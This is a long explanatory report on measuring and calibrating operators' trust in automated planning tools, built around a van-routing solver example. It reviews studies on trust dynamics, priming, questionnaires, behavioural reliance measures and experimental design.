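According to Lee and See, trust declines gradually after a fault and recovers gradually once the fault is fixed. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Lee and Moray analysed these changes as a time series and found that a first-order differential equation could describe them. In such an equation, a fault affects trust most at first, then by ever smaller amounts. The equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how much operators relied on the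 automation. Part of this fit may reflect people's tendency to keep doing what they did a moment ago.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose trust and capability share a scale from 0 to 100, and trust moves 30 per cent of the way to the solver's true capability each time the operator learns how good a plan was:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (capability − old trust)

The operator's trust and the solver's capability both start at 80. A faulty update then cuts the solver's capability to 40. Trust lags behind, falling to 68, 60 and 54 over the next three results, so the operator still over-trusts the solver by 14 points. If a technician now restores the solver to 80, trust climbs to 62, 67 and 71 over the next three results, and the same lag leaves the operator under-trusting it by 9 points.

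At the van firm, the lag depends on how often operators learn the results. In the illustration, their trust comes within 5 points of the faulty solver's capability after six results. That takes six working days if operators see the overnight reruns every morning, but half a year if the firm circulates one result a month.

Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour has a disproportionate effect on trust, and that people who start with unreliable automation trust it less even after it improves. If a firm installs a half-finished solver and fixes it later, operators may therefore trust it less long after the faults are gone.

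An operator's trust can also stop changing if they stop using the solver. Suppose two operators plan by hand whenever their trust is below 60, and learn about the solver only on mornings when they use it. One has trust of 80 and the other 90 when the solver's capability drops to 40. After two bad results their trust is 59.6 and 64.5, and then a technician repairs the solver. The second operator keeps using it, and their trust climbs back towards 80. The first carries on planning by hand, so they see no evidence of the repair. Lee and See think this kind of feedback can lead people to adopt either fully automatic or fully manual control, and that it may explain why small differences in initial trust can become large.

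A solver can avoid this problem. People can't observe an automatic pump controller while they run the pump by hand, but the firm can run its solver in the background every morning and show the solver's distance beside the operator's.

People check automation less often when they trust it highly, so they can miss its faults. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants got better at detecting failures of automated engine monitoring after monitoring the engines themselves for ten minutes. Occasionally planning a round by hand might also keep van operators alert.

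### Telling operators what the tool is for

New operators have no record of results to go on, so their trust depends heavily on what they read about the tool's purpose. A description that promises too much can lead them to abandon the tool. Lee and See cite research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when they found it was imperfect.

The firm should explain what the tool optimises, what it ignores and where operators should not use it. Its statement might read:

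- The tool looks for short rounds that meet every delivery window and load limit. It may stop before it finds the shortest.
- It ignores street closures, drivers' waiting time and slow customers. On Thursdays, close the market street on the map before you start it.
- Do not rely on it alone for rounds of more than 80 customers. Nobody has checked its plans for rounds that large.

Each omission needs an instruction like the one for Thursdays, or operators may know about the problem without knowing what to do. Lee and See describe two studies that support telling operators about a tool's limits. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on how reliability varied with the situation. Pilots who knew that a display of predicted aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data.

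Knowing the tool's purpose can also help operators make sense of a plan that surprises them. For *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Clare (2013) had 48 people direct four simulated vehicles with the help of an automated planner. Afterwards, 35 per cent wrote that they had wanted to assign vehicles themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices. Clare notes that the planner may have accounted for fuel, speed or equipment that they had not considered. Of all participants, 42 per cent said their trust fell during the missions and 17 per cent said it rose. Clare recommends that the software give reasons for its decisions, so that operators do not have to learn how the algorithm works.

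### Priming operators before a mission

Priming means exposing people to something that influences their later judgement. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) primed three groups to different levels of trust before the groups supervised uncrewed vehicles. Clare's thesis gives details of what appears to be the same experiment, which used the simulator from the replanning and objective-function studies.

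After a tutorial, one group read six real comments from earlier users who liked the planner. A second group read six from users who disliked it, and a third read none. Everyone then completed two 20-minute missions and rated their trust every two minutes. The main measure of performance was the share of the map that the vehicles searched.

Before the missions, reading praise raised trust ratings by 14 per cent compared with reading nothing, and by 21 per cent compared with reading complaints. On average, these differences lasted through the missions, but the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire at the end. Reading complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing.

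Across all participants, priming had no significant effect on the area searched, but it may have affected errors. Participants destroyed a target by mistake or against orders in 14 missions, 11 of them in the group that had read complaints. Clare suspects that this group had less spare attention, because at two points they answered messages more slowly than the group that had read praise.

The performance gain that Clare, Cummings and Repenning report comes from people who often played computer or video games. According to the thesis, 18 participants played at least weekly, and they began with more trust in the planner than the others did. Among these 18, those who had read complaints searched 66.0 per cent of the map and those who had read praise searched 59.6 per cent, a relative difference of about 10 per cent. Those who had read complaints also requested new plans more often and created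 more search tasks, which sent vehicles to places the planner was neglecting.

This evidence is weak because the comparison involves only 11 people, the difference in area was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.086), and neither group differed significantly from the gamers who had read nothing. Clare also singled out gamers only after noticing that they used the interface faster. Priming did not significantly change behaviour or performance among the other 30 participants. The 2015 abstract states that priming had a substantial impact on performance, but the thesis supports this for frequent players at most.

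Even if the effect is real, it depends on how good the planner is. When one person accepted every plan and added no search tasks, the vehicles searched 56.2 per cent of the map, while participants averaged 63.0 per cent. The plans left room for improvement, so distrust that made people intervene could be useful. With a solver that is already within one per cent of the best known plan, the same distrust would mostly waste the operator's time.

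### Simulating trust, workload and performance

Clare built a computer simulation to predict such effects before testing them on people. It divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates how fast the vehicles search new ones:

new cells per second = (planner's speed + operator's contribution) × share of cells not yet searched

The operator's contribution depends on trust. In the model, an operator expects a certain rate of progress and notices the actual rate after a delay. If progress falls short, the operator rates the planner lower, and trust declines with a lag like the one in the illustration above. Lower trust leads the operator to create more search tasks and request more plans. This usually speeds up the search, which narrows the shortfall and lets trust recover. Meanwhile, the operator's expectations move towards the progress they have seen.

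High workload can reverse the benefit. Once the operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, each intervention achieves less, and at 100 per cent it achieves nothing. Progress then slows and the operator's trust falls further, so they intervene even more.

Clare checked that the model behaved sensibly with extreme inputs, then compared it with three earlier experiments. The first had supplied the data for building the model, the second used the same simulator with a heavier workload, and the third involved a different system for directing search-and-rescue robots. For the first experiment, the model closely matched the area searched (R² above 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). It matched operators' actions much less well, with an R² of at most 0.40 for how often they created search tasks and 0.04 for how often they requested plans.

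The close match for area is a weak test of the model's account of trust, because a formula with one constant speed and no trust term does nearly as well. If the combined speed is a constant *v*, the share searched after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*vt*/4150). A speed of 4.9 cells per second gives 76 per cent after 20 minutes, and the best-performing group averaged 76.6 per cent.

The priming experiment was a harder test because Clare made the predictions in advance. It also varied the reference line on a chart of the area searched, showing some participants a demanding line and others an easy one. In one of each person's two missions, the chart ran two minutes late.

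| Change | Predicted share of map searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, no comments or praise | 68.6%, 62.7% or 60.3% | No significant difference overall; 66.0% with complaints and 59.6% with praise among gamers |
| Demanding or easy reference line | 67.5% or 62.7% | No significant difference |
| Immediate or delayed chart | 66.1% or 63.1% | No significant difference |

The predictions for gamers were close, but partly for the wrong reasons. Clare had assumed that complaints would lower initial trust by 23 per cent and praise would raise it by 12 per cent. Among gamers, complaints did not lower trust significantly, while praise raised it by about 23 per cent. The demanding line was meant to raise expectations and so prompt more intervention, but it lowered expectations and left people frustrated and less confident. Once the data were known, Clare reran the model with a smaller change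 in expectations, based on participants' ratings, and its results fitted the data.

The model also predicts that the vehicles search the most ground when operators' initial trust is about 25 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, which produces 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes. Operators with less trust overload themselves, and those with more intervene too rarely. But to keep half of all operators below 70 per cent busy throughout a mission, initial trust must be 80 to 100 in the model.

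These recommendations conflict because the model uses trust to control how often people intervene. Accurate trust depends on what the planner can do, not on the workload the designer wants. A designer who wants operators to intervene less should change the prompts or make the controls faster, rather than try to change operators' opinion of the planner. The model can help designers choose which of these changes to test. For example, it suggests that people who cope well until they are 90 per cent busy could usefully create about 6 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 4.5 for people who become overloaded at 50 per cent. However, the model needs data from an existing system and omits some important behaviour. One participant wrote that when a lot was happening "it was easier to just trust" the planner, whereas overloaded operators in the model intervene more.

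Some evidence supports Clare's underlying idea that operators do better if their trust is accurate early. Trust stayed roughly level in the 17 missions that covered the most ground, but in the 15 that covered the least, it started higher and fell during the mission, perhaps too late to help.

### Correcting a bias honestly

Critics could object that priming manipulates people. The comments in the experiment were real, but Clare chose them for their tone, and a reader could easily have taken six complaints as a fair sample of opinion. The reference lines were more misleading. Participants were told in training that the line showed the average of previous users, but the demanding line came from only the best earlier missions and the easy one from only the worst.

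Priming can be defended as a way to correct a known bias. Some people arrive with too much trust, and leaving that trust uncorrected also has drawbacks. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, suggests identifying recruits who are too trusting or too distrustful and priming them appropriately. This could shorten their training and reduce how much they need to see of the system's actual performance. Because the effects wear off, Clare, Cummings and Repenning suggest repeating the priming during missions.

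This defence works only if the trainer knows which way each person is biased and by how much. In the earlier example, the solver succeeds on 60 mornings in 100, while one operator estimates 90 and another 30. If complaints lower both estimates by 20 points, the first operator's error shrinks from 30 points to 10, but the second's grows from 30 to 50. Showing both operators the solver's record moves each of them towards 60, and the trainer doesn't have to guess their biases from whether they play video games. Reducing people's exposure to actual performance also seems unwise, since they need that evidence to judge the solver.

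Training can still correct a bias honestly if the information it gives operators is true, representative and open to checking. If past forecasts show that new operators overestimate the solver when time windows are tight, the trainer can tell them so and show the figures. Colleagues' opinions can also be useful if the trainer includes both praise and complaints and presents them alongside the solver's record.

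Practice should follow the same rule. The van firm could give each new operator ten past rounds, ask whether the solver's plan came within 5 per cent of the best one found later, and reveal the answer after each. Seven rounds should have wide time windows and three tight ones, to match the firm's record. A trainer can add more tight rounds, but should explain that they are rarer at work than in practice, or operators will think the solver fails more often than it does.

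Operators need retraining whenever the solver changes. The firm can explain what changed, run last month's rounds through the new version and show the old and new results side by side. Operators, including those who had given up on the solver, can then revise their trust in one session instead of waiting weeks for new results.

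## Testing whether the design produces appropriate trust

Operators' comments are a poor test of a new display, as the favourable reviews of the Monash prototype showed. Designers need to run experiments with solvers whose quality they know, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement.

### A test procedure for the van firm

The firm could take 60 old rounds and run a strong solver for hours to find the best plan it can for each. It could then prepare good, medium and poor simulated solvers like those in the Monash experiments. For the medium and poor ones, it could run its old hill climber from many starting plans and keep results about 15 per cent longer than the best plan for the medium solver and 30 per cent longer for the poor one. The Monash plans may not have been local optima. These would be, so they would be as hard to improve as the plans operators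 see at work.

Each participant uses only one version of the interface, so what they learn from one version cannot affect how they use another. They judge plans from all three solvers in random order. The firm can then compare each person's trust in the three solvers, so people who trust all software do not distort the result.

The versions should differ in one feature at a time. If the firm adds a lower bound, a new map and a re-optimise button together, it cannot tell which changed people's judgement. To test a replay and an editing tool, it needs four versions: one with neither feature, one with only the replay, one with only the editing tool, and one with both. The version with both would show whether editing undoes the over-trust that a replay can create.

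For every plan, participants estimate how many kilometres too long it is, then either send it out or look for a better one. The firm scores the plan they finally send. Participants rate their trust in each solver after seeing its last plan. The study therefore measures trust, reliance and solution quality separately. Some participants should skip the estimates, in case being asked for them makes people check more carefully.

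The firm should also decide before testing what will count as over-trust and under-trust, as *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) recommends. Otherwise it could choose definitions afterwards that favour the new design.

### What questionnaires measure

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) laid the groundwork for the most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, then average all 12.

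*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale with people who read short descriptions of AI tools, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. Trust scores were higher when the tool was described as having performed well or treated its user fairly. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the tool's advice. But nobody used a real tool, so these results do not show that the scale predicts behaviour.

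The scale has other weaknesses. The statement "I am familiar with the system" correlated only weakly with the rest, so an operator's score could rise after a month simply because the tool has become familiar. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a tool. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's scale database also object that the scale's developers tested single words but published whole statements, without reporting how they derived the statements from the words.

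Twelve statements are too many to answer after every plan, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-statement version that covers confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. In one study, the full scale averaged 3.45 for a poor assistant and 5.05 for a good one, a difference of 1.60. The short version averaged 2.66 and 5.22, a difference of 2.56. A designer who tested the old interface with the full scale and the new one with the short version could mistake the larger difference for an improvement in people's judgement.

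A single question, such as "How much do you trust this solver?", is quicker still and can detect changes in trust from plan to plan. But a careless answer has more effect when there are no others to average it with, and the number does not show what the person was judging. Researchers often write their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare.

The van firm's forecasts of how often a solver will succeed are more useful, because the firm can check them. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a similar scale, on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria.

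Separate ratings for performance, process and purpose can show what changed an operator's opinion, but a higher rating may not lead to better work. Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people correct a program's labels on animal pictures in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. In each round, the program mislabelled 5 of 15 pictures and marked those labels as low-confidence. One group saw it mislabel cats and dogs, which it had learned to recognise, while the other saw it mislabel animals it had not learned, such as squirrels.

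The second group gave higher ratings for process, meaning they felt they better understood how the program worked, but they corrected fewer of its errors. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings for performance and purpose, or in their stated willingness to rely on the program. A designer who looked only at process ratings would have preferred the condition in which people did worse. But the different pictures may have made the task harder, so misplaced trust is only one possible explanation.

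### What behaviour measures

Acceptance and override rates record what people do, but they do not show whether people accepted the right plans. Suppose an operator receives 20 plans, of which 10 are good, 5 medium and 5 poor. Checking a plan saves an average of 12 km if it is poor, 6 km if it is medium and nothing if it is good. Each check takes time worth 5 km of driving. The best policy is to check only the medium and poor plans, which gives a net saving of

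5 × 12 + 5 × 6 − 10 × 5 = 40 km.

An operator who checks 10 plans at random also sends out half the plans unchecked. On average, this operator saves 45 km of driving but spends the equivalent of 50 km on checking, a net loss of 5 km. The two operators have the same overall rate of unchecked acceptance, so the firm has to record that rate separately for each solver.

Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and others that compared people's behaviour with an ideal. Participants could inspect images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an automated aid. The researchers rewarded both speed and accuracy, so they could calculate how many images people ought to delegate. Delegating more than that, say 18, might count as over-trust, and delegating fewer, say 10, as under-trust.

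Even accepting good advice does not prove good judgement, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that avoid this problem by asking people to decide before they see the advice. The first is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and the second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A van operator would rarely draw up a whole plan before running the solver, but the firm could use these measures for smaller decisions, such as which van should collect a late parcel.

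Time spent checking is also ambiguous. Four minutes on a plan could mean careful inspection or a confusing screen, and ten seconds could mean blind trust or long experience. Comparing times across solvers is more informative. An operator who spends one minute on good plans and four on poor ones is directing effort where it is useful, unlike one who spends two minutes on every plan. The firm can also ask people to mark the weak parts of a plan on the map. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used a similar method, asking participants to flag errors in AI systems' written reasoning and to state their agreement and trust.

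### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

People can say they trust a navigation system in rush hour and still take their usual road. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses this example to separate trust as an attitude from the intention to rely on something. In its model, people weigh how trustworthy the system seems against the risks of managing without it. Someone with an accurate view of the system can still make the wrong choice because they misjudge the alternative or dislike risk.

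A van operator might therefore rate their trust in the solver 3 out of 7 and still use its plan because their own would be worse. Another might rate it 6 and still check every route on the day of an important delivery. Neither operator is being inconsistent, and Alarcon and Capiola likewise treat trust as only one of several attitudes that lead to behaviour. To interpret a mismatch between ratings and behaviour, the firm needs to ask operators how long they think the routes would be if they planned them by hand, and record how much time they had.

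One measure can also improve without the other. A display might improve operators' estimates without changing the plans they send out, perhaps because searching for a better plan takes too long. In that case, the firm should improve the editing tool rather than the display. If operators send out better plans but their estimates do not improve, the firm might have made corrections easier without helping them judge the solver.

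### Comparing two designs

Suppose participants who use two versions of the interface give these average trust ratings out of 7. The spread is the highest rating minus the lowest.

| Design | Good solver | Medium solver | Poor solver | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Design B has better resolution than design A, since its users trust the good solver 1.5 points more than the medium one, while A's users trust the two equally. A firm that wanted as much trust as possible would still choose A, because its average is (5.0 + 5.0 + 3.5)/3 = 4.5, against (6.0 + 4.5 + 2.5)/3 ≈ 4.3 for B. But B's average is lower only because its users rightly trust the two weaker solvers less.

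Average ratings can hide what individuals think. If half of A's users rate the good solver 6 and the medium one 4, and the other half do the reverse, both solvers average 5.0. Every user sees a difference, but half of them rate the worse solver higher. The firm should therefore also count how many people put the three solvers in the right order.

Like the Monash ratings, those for design B do not establish calibration, but participants' estimates of the excess distance can help. Two groups could give exactly the ratings in row B and make very different estimates:

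| | Good solver | Medium solver | Poor solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| True excess distance | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| First group's estimate | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Second group's estimate | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The first group ranks the solvers correctly but over-trusts the medium one by 10 points and the poor one by 20. The second group's estimates are 15 points apart, the same as the true figures, but it under-trusts every solver by 10 points. Its members will waste time trying to shorten plans that are already the best known. The average error is 10 points in both groups, so the firm should report the direction of errors as well as their size.

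Estimates like these may also fill a gap in the research. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no paper that explained how to calculate appropriate trust when a decision is not simply right or wrong. Route plans are an example, because a plan can be 2 per cent too long or 30 per cent too long.

### How researchers measure calibration

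Most research does not include this test. Wischnewski and colleagues found over 1,000 papers in their search and kept 96. They excluded, for example, studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but ignored how capable the system was. They also excluded many papers for ordinary reasons, such as duplication, so 96 in 1,000 is not the share of trust studies that measure calibration.

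Even in these 96 papers, the most common method was to check whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. The table of designs A and B shows this comparison. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against relying on this method because it cannot detect over-trust or under-trust. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. This is closer to measuring calibration, but people whose trust follows reliability may still overreact to changes in it. Only 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal.

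Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published from 2012 to mid-2022. Nearly 40 per cent measured appropriate trust by self-report, about 26 per cent by behaviour and nearly 20 per cent by both. Definitions also varied. Some papers defined appropriate trust as a match between perceived and actual performance, while others defined it by behaviour, as the share of tasks in which people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. A related term, "warranted trust", can mean trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. This excludes cases where an operator trusts a trustworthy system for an unrelated reason, such as its branding.

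More recently, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, selected from 729 search results, and found three competing ways to classify the same behaviour. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, for example, counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. A designer comparing over-reliance figures from two studies therefore has to check how the term was defined in each. Benk and Sokol add that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way.

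There is more agreement that no single measure is enough. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes experiments that combine people's agreement with an AI system, the accuracy of their final answers and their self-reported trust. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about performance and whether the person's actions suit the risk of the task.

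### Threats to validity

Short sessions mostly capture first impressions. Harris and colleagues' participants judged the program after two practice rounds and five real ones, each lasting 18 seconds. A third of the experiments in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measured trust only once. The van firm should run its test over several days and change one solver's quality halfway through to see how quickly operators notice.

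Students may not behave like planners, who know the streets and have their own habits. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies. The firm could use students to discard bad designs cheaply, then test the best one or two with its own operators on real working mornings.

Small groups can miss important effects. Harris and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people across two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. With ten people in each group, as in the second Monash experiment, the difference would have to be more than two and a half times as large to have the same chance of being detected. Few firms employ 128 planners, but each planner can judge many plans. This makes the estimates for that planner more precise, though it does not show how other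 planners would behave.

Charts can lead participants to an answer, as the adjusted axes in the first Monash experiment may have done. Each version should use the same fixed scale unless the firm is testing the scale. The firm should also include some plans with a wrong display, such as a poor plan rated as high confidence. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people over-trusted unreliable cues about uncertainty, so people can also place too much trust in a display meant to calibrate their trust in the solver.

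Participants who risk nothing may accept whatever the tool suggests. About 78 per cent of the experiments that Mehrotra and colleagues examined included some risk, but usually through points or bonus payments. Only one involved a task that was risky in itself, taking apart vehicle batteries. Participants with time to spare may instead check plans that a busy operator would send straight out.

The firm might pay each participant a bonus of £10 per plan, minus 10p for every kilometre by which the final plan exceeds the best known one and 20p for every minute spent. A ten-minute check then costs the participant £2, so it pays only if it shortens the plan by more than 20 km. The firm should set these deductions to match its real costs, or participants will learn to check too much or too little.

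### When to reject or change the interface

| Result | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Trust in the poor solver rises and its final plans do not improve | Reject the new feature, even if operators like it |
| Average trust rises but the gap between good and poor solvers does not | Reject any claim of better judgement; look for features that reassure without giving evidence |
| Operators rank the solvers correctly but underestimate how long the plans are | Add a bound or a record of past results, then retest |
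| Operators overestimate the faults of good plans | Show comparisons with the best plans found later, and check that a weak bound is not causing alarm |
| Operators check good and poor plans equally often | Make the signs of a doubtful plan easier to see before checking starts |
| Estimates improve but final plans do not | Keep the display and make editing faster or more powerful |
| The time spent checking costs more than the kilometres saved | Simplify the check or prompt for it only on doubtful plans |
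| The group average looks good but several operators trust the poor solver most | Find out which cue misled them, and change it before release |
| Operators follow a bound or confidence rating that is wrong | Show where the figure comes from, and withhold it when the software cannot support it |
| Trust stays high for days after a solver gets worse | Report results sooner and mark the change on the first screen |
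| The benefit appears with students but not with planners | Do not release the design on the students' results |
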